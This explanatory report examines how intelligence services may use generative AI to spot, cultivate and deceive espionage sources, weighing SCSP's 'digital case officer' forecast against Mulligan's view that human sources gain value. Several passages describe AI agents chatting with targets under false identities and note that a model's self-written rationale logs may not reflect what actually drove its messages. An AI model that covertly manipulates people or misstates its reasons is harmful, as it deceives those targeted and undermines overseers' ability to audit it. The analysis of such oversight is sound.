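# How State Intelligence Services Are Likely to Use Generative AI in Espionage

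## How spying works and what generative AI adds to it

Espionage is the covert collection of information that someone else wants to keep secret. States do much of it with machines, by intercepting messages, photographing military bases from orbit and breaking into computer networks. They also get information through people, which intelligence services call human intelligence. A case officer, who works for the service, finds someone with access to secrets and persuades that person to pass them on. Spies call this person an agent, but "source" is clearer because "agent" now also means software that carries out tasks by itself.

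Generative AI is software that produces text, speech, images or video on request. Much of a case officer's work consists of writing to strangers, posing as someone else and keeping a conversation going, and this software can now do versions of all three at very little cost. Some observers expect services to spy on a far larger scale as a result. Others expect a return to face-to-face meetings, because nobody will trust a message or a voice. A third group expects little to change. Which of them is right depends a good deal on which parts of the work AI can take over.

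### The recruitment cycle

The CIA teaches recruitment as a sequence of steps, which Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* describes in the agency's journal. The first is spotting, or finding people who could supply what analysts or policymakers want to know. In assessing, the officer checks whether the person really has access to that information and begins to work out their motives, weaknesses and temperament. Developing means building a relationship, partly to learn more and partly to see how the person responds to small requests. At the recruitment step, the person agrees to spy. Handling the source can then last for decades and involves training, secret meetings, questions and payment. Finally, the officer hands the source to a colleague or breaks off contact.

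Development is slow and incremental. An officer helps with a visa or gives advice on a minor problem, and the other person feels indebted. The officer's first request may be for something nearly worthless, classically an internal telephone directory, but someone who has handed over one non-public document finds it easier to hand over the next. Over time, the officer moves from acquaintance to friend to confidant. Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer who appears in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, used to pray with a secretly devout source in a country that did not allow religion.

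A good conversation can matter more than money in getting secrets from a spy. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer close to bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to sell information for $50,000, meaning to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the head of KGB counterintelligence at the embassy, paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the Soviets cared above all about his safety, and asked how they could protect him without knowing who inside the KGB might report him to the CIA. Ames wrote out a list of nearly every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union, and went on spying until his arrest nine years later.

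Nobody had spotted or developed Ames, which is typical. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began after 1990, 60 percent volunteered. Foreign services recruited 60 percent of the rest, and family or friends brought in the others, so the textbook cycle accounts for roughly a quarter of the 67. The count includes people who leaked to the press, which raises the share of volunteers, and other countries may differ. Still, AI that approaches strangers would improve only one of the ways services acquire sources.

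### Money, ideology, compromise and ego

Case officers learn four motives for spying under the acronym MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953 to support both a wife and a mistress. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba out of ideology for more than 16 years without a salary from Havana. Compromise means blackmail or other coercion. Ego covers vanity, but also the resentment of a passed-over officer or sidelined diplomat who wants to hurt the institution that slighted them.

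Spies' motives have changed over time. Money was a motive for 45 percent of the Americans in Herbig's data who began spying in the 1980s, and for 28 percent of those who began later. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive in the later group, at 22 percent. Recruiting through compromise has a poor reputation among professionals. Burkett writes that coerced people do just enough to avoid punishment and may turn on the officer, which is why CIA training discourages the method.

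Burkett considers MICE too crude. Popov wanted money, but his case officer, George Kisevalter, also reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime, and an officer who treated Popov as hired help might have lost him. In place of MICE, Burkett recommends six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking and social proof. MICE helps an officer guess who might spy, while Cialdini's principles help the officer move a particular person from one step to the next. The difference matters for AI because the first task mostly involves gathering and sifting facts about people, and the second involves conversation.

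### False flags, impersonation and influence operations

Much of this persuasion involves lying about who is asking. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a reference work for US counterintelligence staff, defines a false-flag recruitment as one in which the source believes they are cooperating with one country's service but is really working for another's. Duane Clarridge, a former CIA officer, called this a common espionage technique and wrote that Israeli officers often posed as CIA officers when they tried to recruit Arabs. CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* includes a looser sense of the term, which covers any operation disguised as someone else's.

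East Germany supplied the best-known examples. In 1961 its foreign intelligence service, under Markus Wolf, sent a theatre director to Paris to win over an interpreter at NATO's command centre, after three other men had failed. According to CIA's *Romeo Spies*, she believed the director was a Danish military intelligence officer, fell in love with him and began to pass him NATO secrets. Denmark belongs to NATO, so the documents seemed to be going to an ally. She was a devout Catholic and wanted to confess, so the East Germans sent one of their own men to pose as a Danish-speaking priest, who absolved her and encouraged her to carry on. University of Nebraska Press' *Cold War Spy Stories from Eastern Europe* (2019) recounts a similar story from Wolf, possibly about the same case, in which an officer posing as a priest conducts a sham wedding for a strict Catholic West German woman.

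The method took a great deal of labour. Wolf's service rejected 99 percent of the men it considered for such work, and gave the rest training and false identities. Surviving files show that preparation could take years. Persuasion's *Cold War Spies and Authoritarian Lies* describes how an East German scout watched Gabriele Kliem, a translator at the US embassy in Bonn, for two years before her future lover approached her. The lover told her he did research for an international peace foundation, so a false flag can be a private body as well as a state.

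Impersonation means posing as a specific real person, such as a minister or a colleague, to obtain information, access or a reaction. The theatre director's Danish officer was invented, and that deception had to last for years, but an impersonator may need only one telephone call, and the victim may never learn that the caller was a spy. An influence operation is a covert effort by a state to change what a foreign audience or its leaders believe or do, and it can succeed without anyone handing over a secret. The same forged recording could serve either purpose. A spy who plays a minister's voice to an aide to get a document is impersonating the minister, while a spy who posts the recording online to discredit the minister is running an influence operation. The success of an influence operation is also harder to establish, because a service can count stolen documents but can only estimate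 how many minds it has changed.

### What three technologies contribute

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, write fluent text in many languages and can tailor it to a particular reader once they have some facts about that person. The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* summarises Soviet guidance from the 1980s on false flags, which prized ethnic Arab recruiters because they came from the same milieu as the local staff of the US offices and knew their national and psychological traits. Such recruiters were scarce, but a model can supply the language and much of the local detail, at least in writing. Models are therefore mainly useful in the development stage of the cycle, when the officer must keep up a long correspondence, but they also help with assessment because they can read years of someone's posts and summarise their grievances.

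A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, and a deepfake is fabricated or altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Both are most directly useful for impersonation, which can bypass the recruitment cycle altogether. Within the cycle, they are almost useless for spotting potential sources, but they matter once contact has begun. During development and recruitment, they can give an invented recruiter a face and a voice for video calls. When a service is running a source, a rival could clone the case officer's voice to trick the source into exposing himself. A service could also fabricate compromising images to blackmail someone into becoming a source, though that person would presumably be as grudging as any other coerced source.

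AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a messaging account, without a person approving each step. In principle, they could connect all the stages. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation, describes how this might work. It grew out of workshops with former officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. The report opens with a scene set in 2028, in which a system picks out a disaffected foreign researcher from his online behaviour and scores him as a prospect. With a human officer's permission, it then chats with him for a week on a technical message board under a false identity. When he offers a secure way to stay in touch, the officer takes over and meets him in person. SCSP expects such software to hold dozens or even hundreds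 of these conversations at once, and later to advise sources on their security and watch them for signs of stress.

These are forecasts about capability from people who want American agencies to adopt the technology, and a language model wrote the opening scene. SCSP also contradicts itself on the main point. It claims in one place that an algorithm cannot build the trust that leads someone to betray a country, but elsewhere it describes an AI persona making contact and building trust. The evidence about the early stages is firmer. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on systems that investigate people and organisations from public data, found that AI agents can run real search tools over many rounds and store what they find about a target, which is most of what spotting requires. But researchers had tested the systems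 in conditions simpler than real work, without opponents planting false leads, and nobody had measured how often the most complete system made things up. The review recommends that human analysts check the work at fixed points.

### Sorting the evidence

Documented cases can show whether intelligence services actually use AI in these ways. In each case, who ran the operation and whether AI played a part are separate questions.

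| | AI use proven | AI use not proven |
|---|---|---|
| State author known | Direct evidence of what a service does with AI | Evidence of what services do; AI's share is a guess |
| State author not known | Evidence of what the tools can do, perhaps in a criminal's hands | A hint at most |

Attribution, the official term for identifying who is behind an operation, can rest on a conviction, an opened archive or a government statement that gives little of its evidence. False flags make attribution harder. If the police had arrested the interpreter in Paris in 1962 and had only her account to go on, they would have looked for a Dane.

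Proof of AI use often comes from the companies that sell it, because they can see what their customers type. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) compares what these companies disclose. Google published a detailed report in January 2025 on how state-aligned groups and others had tried to misuse its Gemini model. Meta reports every quarter on the influence operations it disrupts on its platforms, but the institute found no such reports on its AI models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that developers of open-weight models release the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can reuse the model. If an intelligence service runs one on its own computers, no provider has a log to publish. Proven cases therefore disproportionately involve operators who chose to use an AI company's account and were caught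 by that company.

### Why the public record misleads

The same distortion affects the whole history of espionage. In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, Moore (2023), who then led Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave the usual reason for secrecy, that sources' lives depend on it. He also told the story of a woman codenamed ECCLESIASTIC who helped deceive the German high command in 1944. A service can wait decades to discuss a success, and it chooses which successes to discuss. Even frank insiders write under supervision. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) thanks the CIA board that reviewed his text before publication and notes that he makes few claims about how officers currently use AI.

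Spies who fail come to light sooner than those who succeed. In *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, Wood and Wiskoff (1992) examined 117 spies and warned that their data covered only those who had been caught and publicly named. Thirty-five of the 117 never got past their first attempt, and 91 percent of those 35 were volunteers. Of the 43 recruited by a foreign service, relatives or friends, 40 passed information. Known cases doubled between the 1950s and the 1970s and doubled again in the 1980s, but the Carter administration's 1977 decision to prosecute spies aggressively may explain part of the rise. Herbig notes that prosecutors still accept plea bargains in some cases to keep counterintelligence methods out of open court, so the method of recruitment is among the details most likely to be missing.

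Suppose, as a made-up example, that a service makes 100 approaches and 10 succeed, and that within five years half the failures become public but only one of the successes does. The public then knows of 45 failures and one success, so a method that works one time in ten appears to work about one time in fifty. Generative AI came into wide use only around 2022, so if it has helped to recruit a source as durable as Montes, that source is probably still at work, and the lack of a famous case is weak evidence that no such source exists.

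The record may also exaggerate AI's part in the cases it contains, because AI companies have reason to publicise misuse that they stopped, and officials who want money for new technology have reason to stress how well their rivals use it. Accounts of a case can still differ long after it is exposed. Kliem's case ended long ago, after a defector's betrayal and a trial, yet in the CIA's account the translator at the American embassy gave her lover thousands of documents over 12 years, while in Persuasion's she gave him hundreds over seven.

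## The case that AI will let services spy on a much larger scale

Recruiting a human source can take an officer months or years, and services have a limited number of officers. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that running networks of spies has also become harder, more expensive and more labour-intensive. People who expect AI to expand espionage think it can make up for the shortage of officers' time. SCSP makes the fullest case for this in its report on the digital case officer.

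The columnist David Ignatius, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World*, wrote that "human spies in the field will become rare." SCSP disagrees. It argues that machines can observe what an adversary does, but only people can reliably reveal what the adversary intends. It adds that some computers are not connected to the internet, so a service needs someone inside the building to reach them. It therefore expects services to use more human sources, with software doing much of the early work of finding and cultivating them.

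### The argument

The case starts from the claim that developing a source consists mostly of research and conversation. If an officer and a prospect first meet online, they can hold the whole conversation in writing. For example, an officer might approach a scientist by mentioning new research in the scientist's field or congratulating them on a recent success.

Language models can do both kinds of work. A model can look up facts about the person before it writes each message (retrieval-augmented generation) and consult a complete record of what both sides have said. SCSP adds that it can keep a cover story straight for months, adjust its tone when the other person seems anxious, and appear on video as an invented person. Anthony Vinci, a former case officer who contributed to SCSP's work, said in One Decision's *Why AI Is Making Espionage Much More Dangerous* (2026) that chatbots could influence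 people much as case officers develop a source. He was talking about propaganda aimed at the public, but the method is the same. Even Mulligan, who thinks AI will make face-to-face spying more important, said in Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* that AI could make case officers more persuasive. A later section covers experiments on how persuasive models are.

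Software can also hold many conversations at once. An officer with time for ten relationships has to choose likely sources, but a system that can maintain hundreds can also pursue unlikely ones, such as a junior clerk who once complained about a boss. SCSP draws an analogy to crime, citing a survey by the security company McAfee in which more than one in three people said they knew someone whom an AI chatbot had approached in an online scam. The analogy is loose, because people often can't tell whether a stranger online was a chatbot, and a swindler needs only one payment, whereas a service needs someone to take risks for years.

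SCSP expects the system to learn from experience which approaches work on which personalities. That would be hard because a service may need years to find out whether a recruit is genuine, whereas an advertiser knows within hours whether people clicked on an advertisement. The service will also have few recruits to learn from.

Surveillance strengthens the case for working online. Officers used to take roundabout routes to meetings to check whether anyone was following them. Cameras can now film the whole route, and a phone that suddenly goes silent is suspicious. The FBI puts this kind of surveillance in its highest category of risk. Talking on a message board keeps officers off camera, although it leaves records.

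The case also rests on competition with rival services, which SCSP says have "no constraints around data exploitation". Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital work until early 2024, also describes adversaries as often free of such limits. SCSP suggests that China uses AI tools to compensate for having fewer officers with experience abroad than Russia has. It also cites Iranian operatives who posed online as Israeli job recruiters in 2024. North Korean hackers used language models to research think tanks and draft deceptive emails to people who study the country, but Russian propagandists had largely given up on generative AI by 2024 because the results were poor. Nearly all of this evidence concerns hacking, phishing or propaganda. SCSP's only claims about recruitment are that China's fake LinkedIn profiles "now likely" use AI-generated pictures and that automated chat could be among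 Iran's tools.

Services that wait will fall behind if rivals are moving ahead. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Ewbank, 2024) warns of obsolescence, "potentially on a short timeline", and *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by the former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier, gives a similar warning. But a rival that recruits more sources does not in itself stop others from recruiting. SCSP makes a better argument, about defence. It expects rivals to use AI to find vulnerable people among their own security-cleared staff before Western systems do. A service that started late would then find the most promising potential sources already under watch.

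### MARA and ALMOND

SCSP's fictional scene, set in 2028, shows how the parts would fit together. A system called MARA targets a mid-career researcher, codenamed ALMOND, in a foreign government's research ministry.

| Step | What MARA does | What the officer decides | Possible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Searches public, commercial and classified data, and flags ALMOND over anonymous posts about research ethics, his travel and signs of frustration | Whether to pursue him | Yes for public data, though tying anonymous posts to a named person is harder |
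| Assessment | Scores his suitability, access and motivation, and proposes an approach | Whether to make contact | Software can write the profile; SCSP gives no evidence that the score predicts who will spy |
| First contact | Chats with him for a week under a false identity | Nothing until he offers a secure way to talk | Yes |
| Handover | Passes on the conversation and an analysis of his mood | Whether to meet him | Yes |
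| Meeting | Helps to prepare a lecture and sends the officer prompts through a wearable device | What to say, in the role of a visiting corporate recruiter | Live prompts, yes; reliable reading of emotion or deceit, no |
| Reporting | Drafts a report and suggests looking into a colleague of ALMOND's | Edits the report, allows research on the colleague and postpones contact | Yes |
| Warning | Notices ALMOND's device connecting to a network linked to cyber-espionage and advises a delay | Accepts the delay | Only for a service that can already monitor his device |
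| Deception | Sees signs that a rival's AI may be manipulating ALMOND's online presence | Approves false information to hide the operation | It can generate the false information, but has no dependable way to detect the manipulation |

Most of the early work is possible today, but the harder steps depend on interception or on judgments that software makes badly. The scene also stops before the most difficult conversation, in which someone asks ALMOND to spy. He has talked to a stranger on a message board and met a corporate recruiter, and nobody has told him that an intelligence service is involved.

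The officer edits a report and puts off contacting the colleague, but she rejects none of the system's recommendations. That may be good judgment, or it may be automation bias, the habit of deferring to a system that sounds confident, which speakers warned about at a 2026 conference described in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. The final steps raise another problem. A disaffected researcher who posts doubts about his government's ethics is the kind of person a counterintelligence service would invent as bait, and AI makes such people easy to invent.

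### The limits SCSP would set

SCSP wants such systems to operate under meaningful human control, a principle from the debate on autonomous weapons. Under this principle, a system must respond to the moral concerns of the people who design and deploy it. Investigators must also be able to trace its actions to at least one person who understands what it can do and is responsible for its effects. In espionage, an accountable officer would make the final decision on whom to target and formally decide whether to recruit them. The officer would also have to approve dangerous tasks for a source and anything that carried serious legal, diplomatic or moral risk. Between those decisions, the software could approach people and talk to them by itself. SCSP compares this to current practice, in which junior officers need a senior officer's approval before they start an operation.

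The system would log every message with a short reason for sending it, hidden from the target. For example, it might record that he had seemed hesitant about money, so it had reassured him about payment. These reasons would help an inspector, but the model that writes the messages also writes the reasons, and they may not be what actually produced the messages. A named officer, such as the head of the CIA station, would answer for each operation, and a second officer would check whether a rival was exploiting it.

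Executive Order 12333, which has governed American intelligence work since 1981, requires agencies to protect information about Americans. SCSP finds it unclear whether an officer who questions a commercial model "collects" the personal information that the model can reproduce. It proposes that agencies treat anything an AI system acquires as collected, so that the existing rules apply. A harder legal question is who would be responsible if a source recruited by AI supplied invented intelligence, or if the other side caught and executed the source. The blame could fall on the programmer, the supervising officer or the director who approved the system.

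SCSP also worries that software, which feels no remorse, might pretend to love a target or exploit a personal tragedy. Human officers have done the same, and Markus Wolf's East German service did so systematically. American rules might stop an American system from doing this, but a service without such rules could try it on hundreds of people, whereas Wolf could train only enough men to target a few.

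Human approval also limits how much espionage can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that finding and developing prospects takes 60 percent of an officer's time, and that meeting and running sources takes the rest. If software did all the early work, the same officer could run at most two and a half times as many sources. A tenfold increase would be possible only if the early work took up at least 90 percent of officers' time today, or if software also ran sources. SCSP's suggestion that software could advise sources on their security and adjust their payments is a step in that direction. Officers might also use the wider choice of prospects to find better sources rather than more.

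### What the CIA and MI6 say they do

Most of the two services' public statements concern information they already hold. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft judgments, edit their prose and check drafts against the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, which included data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. He also said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement, while SCSP's summary of the event calls it AI-assisted. Ellis expects officers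 to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

The public evidence on using AI to work with sources is much thinner. Ewbank wrote that AI can identify potential sources and map their daily routines, but did not say how often the CIA uses it that way. The most direct statement is from a CIA spokesperson, quoted in Station HYPO's *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide* (2025), who said the agency is "exploiting many of the same technologies to recruit spies and steal information." The spokesperson was answering a question about the digital environment in general, so the technologies may not include language models.

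The heads of both services have spoken about AI in broader terms. Metreweli (2025), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, said that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, would use AI to "augment, not replace" human skills, and that its officers would become as comfortable with computer code as with human sources. Metreweli also said that MI6 must remain "a very human agency", citing a foreign source who had worked with it for decades and took the risks because of its values and integrity. Six months later, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) used almost the same line about code and human sources in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, and added that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology. These remarks show what the leaders want their staff and suppliers to hear, but give little evidence of what officers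 do.

The agency's intentions are clearer from Ratcliffe's figures on purchasing. The CIA often used to take three years or more to buy a new piece of technology and check its security. It now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it made nearly 400 in half a year. It also wants several suppliers. Ellis said in April that the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI. Anthropic, an AI company whose staff contributed to SCSP's report, had recently refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An American service may therefore face limits from its suppliers as well as from the law.

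*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), a personal view published in the CIA's journal by one retired and two serving employees, goes further than anything the agency's leadership has said. It describes three stages in which AI starts as a tool, becomes a collaborator, and finally finds and exploits openings to influence adversaries by itself. The paper concerns influence and strategy, and does not discuss how to recruit a source.

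### What the expansion view predicts

SCSP wrote in September 2025 about the next one to three years, so if it is right, the effects it expects should be visible by late 2028. Officials, researchers and contractors should report many more approaches from foreign services, including approaches to people once too junior to be worth an officer's time. The approaches should be long, well-informed conversations, because a large number of single deceptive messages would show only that hackers and swindlers had better tools. Services with few officers or linguists should gain the most. Investigators should also find cases of one operator running dozens of false identities, with logs showing that software chose the targets and talked to them until an officer took over.

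If the expansion view is right, services should recruit more sources as well as approach more people. More approaches alone would not prove the view, because a service could send a hundred times as many messages and gain no sources. Most of the recent American spies in Herbig's study were volunteers, and that share should fall if AI makes services much better at finding and winning over people who would never have come forward. Court cases take years to appear, so the earliest evidence will probably come from failed approaches. But if approaches keep multiplying and by the early 2030s no court case has involved a source whom AI helped to recruit, the expansion view will look doubtful.

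## The case that AI makes human spies more valuable

Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America, considers the same technology as SCSP but makes a different forecast. In the March 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, he argues that AI will make human sources more important and revive ways of reaching them that are thousands of years old. He writes about what officers ought to do, so his article is not evidence that any service has changed its methods.

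Mulligan gives three reasons, which he considers largely independent. He assumes only that AI does not exterminate or subjugate humanity and that people keep some access to secrets. By "more valuable" he means that one additional source would add more than it does today. Mulligan wrote partly in reply to Ignatius's prediction that human spies will become rare, but both could be right, since scarcity often makes each additional source more valuable.

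### When everyone has good satellites

A technology stops giving its owners an advantage once everyone else can buy it. Only countries with a space programme could once photograph a foreign air base from orbit. Today anyone can order commercial satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and software to analyse them. Mulligan expects AI to make other kinds of technical collection just as widely available, so that America's rivals will gather material comparable to its own. The advantage will then come from information that machines cannot collect.

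He compares this to pool betting on horses, in which people bet against one another and the track takes a cut. Experienced gamblers used to win by noticing details such as a horse's slight injury. In the 1980s some people began to make enormous profits from racing data and statistics. Now every serious bettor has the data, and the odds already reflect it. If everyone's model gives a horse a one-in-five chance, the crowd will bet on it until a winning dollar pays about five dollars, less the track's cut, and someone who has only the model will slowly lose money. A bettor who sees the horse limping, however, knows something the odds do not yet include.

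Mulligan argues that human sources supply that kind of knowledge. Like SCSP, he cites foreign leaders' intentions and computers kept off the internet, but he adds a newer example, the off-switches for advanced AI systems, which their designers would have to hide from the AI. Moore made the related point in 2023 that a service can tell a source what to look for, and a source can raise a question that nobody at headquarters had thought to ask.

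The comparison with betting is limited because bettors compete only with one another, whereas a government wants to know about a coming attack even if its rivals know just as much. A human source is also less useful wherever technical collection obtains the same facts. Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer whose company builds AI agents for intelligence work, told Ignatius, in the column that Station HYPO reposted, that when a leader makes a decision, someone has to take a step that shows up in data. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, by Emily Harding, a specialist in intelligence and technology, argues that true secrets are far rarer than they were just after the Cold War, which changes how much risk is justified to obtain them. The first argument therefore depends on how many secrets only a person can obtain, which nobody has measured.

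### Sorting real calls from fake ones

Mulligan's second argument concerns deception. Suppose that for every real telephone call of intelligence value, a hostile state uses AI to add ten fake ones full of carefully chosen falsehoods. If the fakes are good enough, any intercepted call has one chance in eleven of being real. A source inside a ministry may know that the minister rang a general on Tuesday evening, but not what they discussed. The source can confirm that the call took place, and the intercept can supply what was said.

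A human source who sorts real calls from fakes has to be very accurate. Suppose there are 20 real calls and 200 fakes, and the source judges nine out of ten correctly. The source will approve 18 real calls and 20 fakes, so an approved call is still slightly more likely to be fake than real. If the source approves the same 18 real calls but only one fake in a hundred, 18 of the 20 approved calls will be real. Few people know enough about a whole government's calls to do that, so in practice each source could sort only the calls of one office. The log of the system that makes the fakes, if one exists, would be more useful, because anyone who copied it could sort every call at once.

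The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026 shows human and technical collection working together. Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* relays a *Financial Times* report that Israel used algorithms to work out the routines of Khamenei's top bodyguards. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Trap for Khamenei*, which draws on the same newspaper, hacked cameras and intercepted phone data showed that Iran's leaders would be at Khamenei's residence that morning, and a CIA source directly confirmed the meeting.

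Accounts differ on which mattered more. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR (2026) that Israel had located Khamenei thanks to the cameras. Just Security, an online forum on national security, published an analysis saying that the American recruitment of a human source had reportedly started the whole effort. CBS News' *CIA intelligence led to strike that killed Khamenei in Iran, source says* credits months of CIA tracking. Officials tend to praise their own service, so it may never be clear how much credit each deserves. If the CIA did have a source at that level, the case supports Mulligan's view that human sources matter for checking what machines collect. It does not test his prediction about fakes, because none of these accounts mentions Iran flooding its own telephone lines with them.

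### Messages that nobody can trust

The third argument is about how officers and sources communicate. Mulligan would believe a friend who told him face to face that he was in trouble and needed money, but he would suspect a scam if the same plea came by email or telephone. He thinks people should be similarly cautious about every electronic message, and that spies already have ways to communicate without them. In a dead drop, one person leaves material in an agreed hiding place and the other collects it later, so the two never meet. In a brush pass, they hand something over while walking past each other in public.

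He writes that a dead drop both delivers the information and gives the officer confidence that it came from the source. He slightly overstates the second point, since a security service that has arrested the source can fill the hiding place itself. But the service would have to find the source first, whereas someone cloning the source's voice may need only a recording and a telephone number.

Mulligan supports the argument with a simple model of communication. A listener, Diane, has some belief about a claim, such as that an attack will come tomorrow, and someone speaks to her about it. She hears the sum of two parts, one that depends on whether the claim is true and one that is pure persuasion. She cannot separate them, so if she finds the speech convincing, either the claim is true or the speaker is eloquent. The more persuasion the speech contains, the less she should change her mind.

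Mulligan gives no formula, but statisticians have a standard one for this kind of problem. Suppose a message is S = T + P, where T is the truthful part and P is the persuasion, and T and P vary independently, each following a bell curve. Diane should move her estimate of T by a fraction V(T) / (V(T) + V(P)) of the difference between what she hears and what she expected to hear, where V is the variance, a measure of how widely each part varies. If both vary equally, she should move halfway. If AI makes the variance of persuasion four times that of truth, she should move only a fifth of the way. If every speaker became more persuasive by the same amount, Diane could subtract that amount and learn as much as before. She loses information only because she cannot tell how much AI has helped a particular speaker.

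Mulligan concludes that it may be rational to put less trust in anything not said in person. But he also wants officers to use AI to be more persuasive in their own meetings. If they do, Diane should also discount what she hears in person, and a source should be warier of a charming case officer.

Even when people distrust voices and faces, they can still trust some electronic messages. If a source signs messages with a secret cryptographic key, an impostor who perfectly copies the source's voice still lacks the key. Mulligan therefore adds that AI may weaken encryption by finding flaws in the software, making it easier to trick people or, eventually, breaking the mathematics, though he allows that it might strengthen encryption instead.

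Covert electronic channels have failed for simpler reasons. Ignatius's column recounts how the CIA communicated with sources through websites that posed as news and hobby pages, including one for Star Wars fans. The sites were similar enough that a security service that caught one source could find others. Iran worked this out around 2010 and China soon afterwards, and by 2012 the agency had lost most of its networks in both countries.

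### Fabricators with better tools

The second argument works only if a service can trust its human sources more than its intercepts, and AI makes human sources harder to trust too. A fabricator is a source, or would-be source, who sells invented intelligence. Some have lost their access and fear being dropped, some want more money, and some have begun working for the other side. Fabrication used to take unusual talent, because the fabricator had to invent a consistent story, add to it regularly and survive questioning. Now he can give a language model his colleagues' names, his office's structure, the substance of their work and his past reports, and ask it for the next one. Typing this into a commercial chatbot would be risky in a police state, but a careful fabricator could run an open-weight model on his own computer. He could make the story more convincing by also describing his case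 officer's personality and usual questions.

Mulligan also worries about foreigners who are not yet sources but who work in a ministry, have a title that suggests access and want extra income. Fabricators with convincing forged photographs or documents used to have an intelligence agency's help. Anyone can now make such forgeries, so an officer who spots one can no longer assume that a hostile service is involved.

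Mulligan argues that falsehoods may overwhelm interception but will only damage human reporting. An officer who deals with a few people can question each of them at length, and Mulligan also wants services to use AI to vet sources. But if he is right that human sources will become more valuable, services will presumably pay more for them, which will attract more fabricators. Many fabricators would volunteer, but a service cannot simply turn volunteers away, because most recent American spies also volunteered. A state that fills its telephone network with fake calls could also send a false source to vouch for them, and the service might then believe both because they agreed.

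### The meeting under the cameras

All three arguments depend on a source being able to get something to an officer without the local security service noticing. Enough surveillance would therefore undercut all of them, which makes them less independent than Mulligan supposes. The journalist Gordon Corera writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The evolving world of MI6* that running a source still almost always requires meeting face to face. But biometric scans, street cameras and data collection, he writes, sometimes make it nearly impossible for MI6 officers to do this under the kind of cover they once used.

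The FBI defines what spies call ubiquitous technical surveillance as the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or locations, according to the US Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). The FBI sorts the data into five kinds: images and physical observation, signals from phones and other devices, payments, travel records, and online activity. In 2015 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that just four transactions in anonymised card data identified the cardholder 90 percent of the time. Some officials in the FBI and partner agencies such as the CIA call the threat from this surveillance "existential".

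The audit describes a 2018 case in which a hacker working for the drug cartel of Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to get call records and location data, then followed the official through the city's cameras and identified the people the official met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential sources and witnesses.

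AI makes it easier to follow well-trained intelligence officers. This used to take several teams, vehicles and long waits, so only the strongest services could do it regularly. Mulligan expects software to treat each time someone walks past a suspected officer as a possible brush pass, identify the passer-by from their face and start watching them at once. Services could also search old records. Harding writes that a service with one picture of a suspected officer meeting a source could trace where that officer had been over the past ten years, and with whom. A source who escapes notice today could therefore be identified years later, when someone runs better software on old footage.

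Mulligan first replies that officers could use stricter technique. An officer could glue a memory card inside a paper cup and drop the cup in the street. Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system could distinguish this from ordinary littering, as long as the officer tosses the cup like rubbish. Setting it down carefully to keep the card from falling out would give the officer away. Mulligan admits in a footnote that a security service might pay passers-by to inspect suspicious litter. A bigger problem is that somebody has to collect the cup. Few people pick up a stranger's litter, so the collector would be much easier to spot than the person who dropped it.

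Mulligan's second reply is that officers need better cover. Suppose cameras record 10,000 dropped cups in a day, one of which holds a memory card, and the software wrongly flags one cup in a hundred. The security service then has about a hundred false leads every day. But if it already suspects 20 foreigners of being intelligence officers, it only has to check what those 20 drop. Mulligan therefore wants more officers who pose as, say, business people and have no visible link to an embassy. He also wants services to guard their officers' names more closely. Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor, sold trainees' names to Moscow, and Mulligan thinks a similar betrayal in the AI era could be catastrophic.

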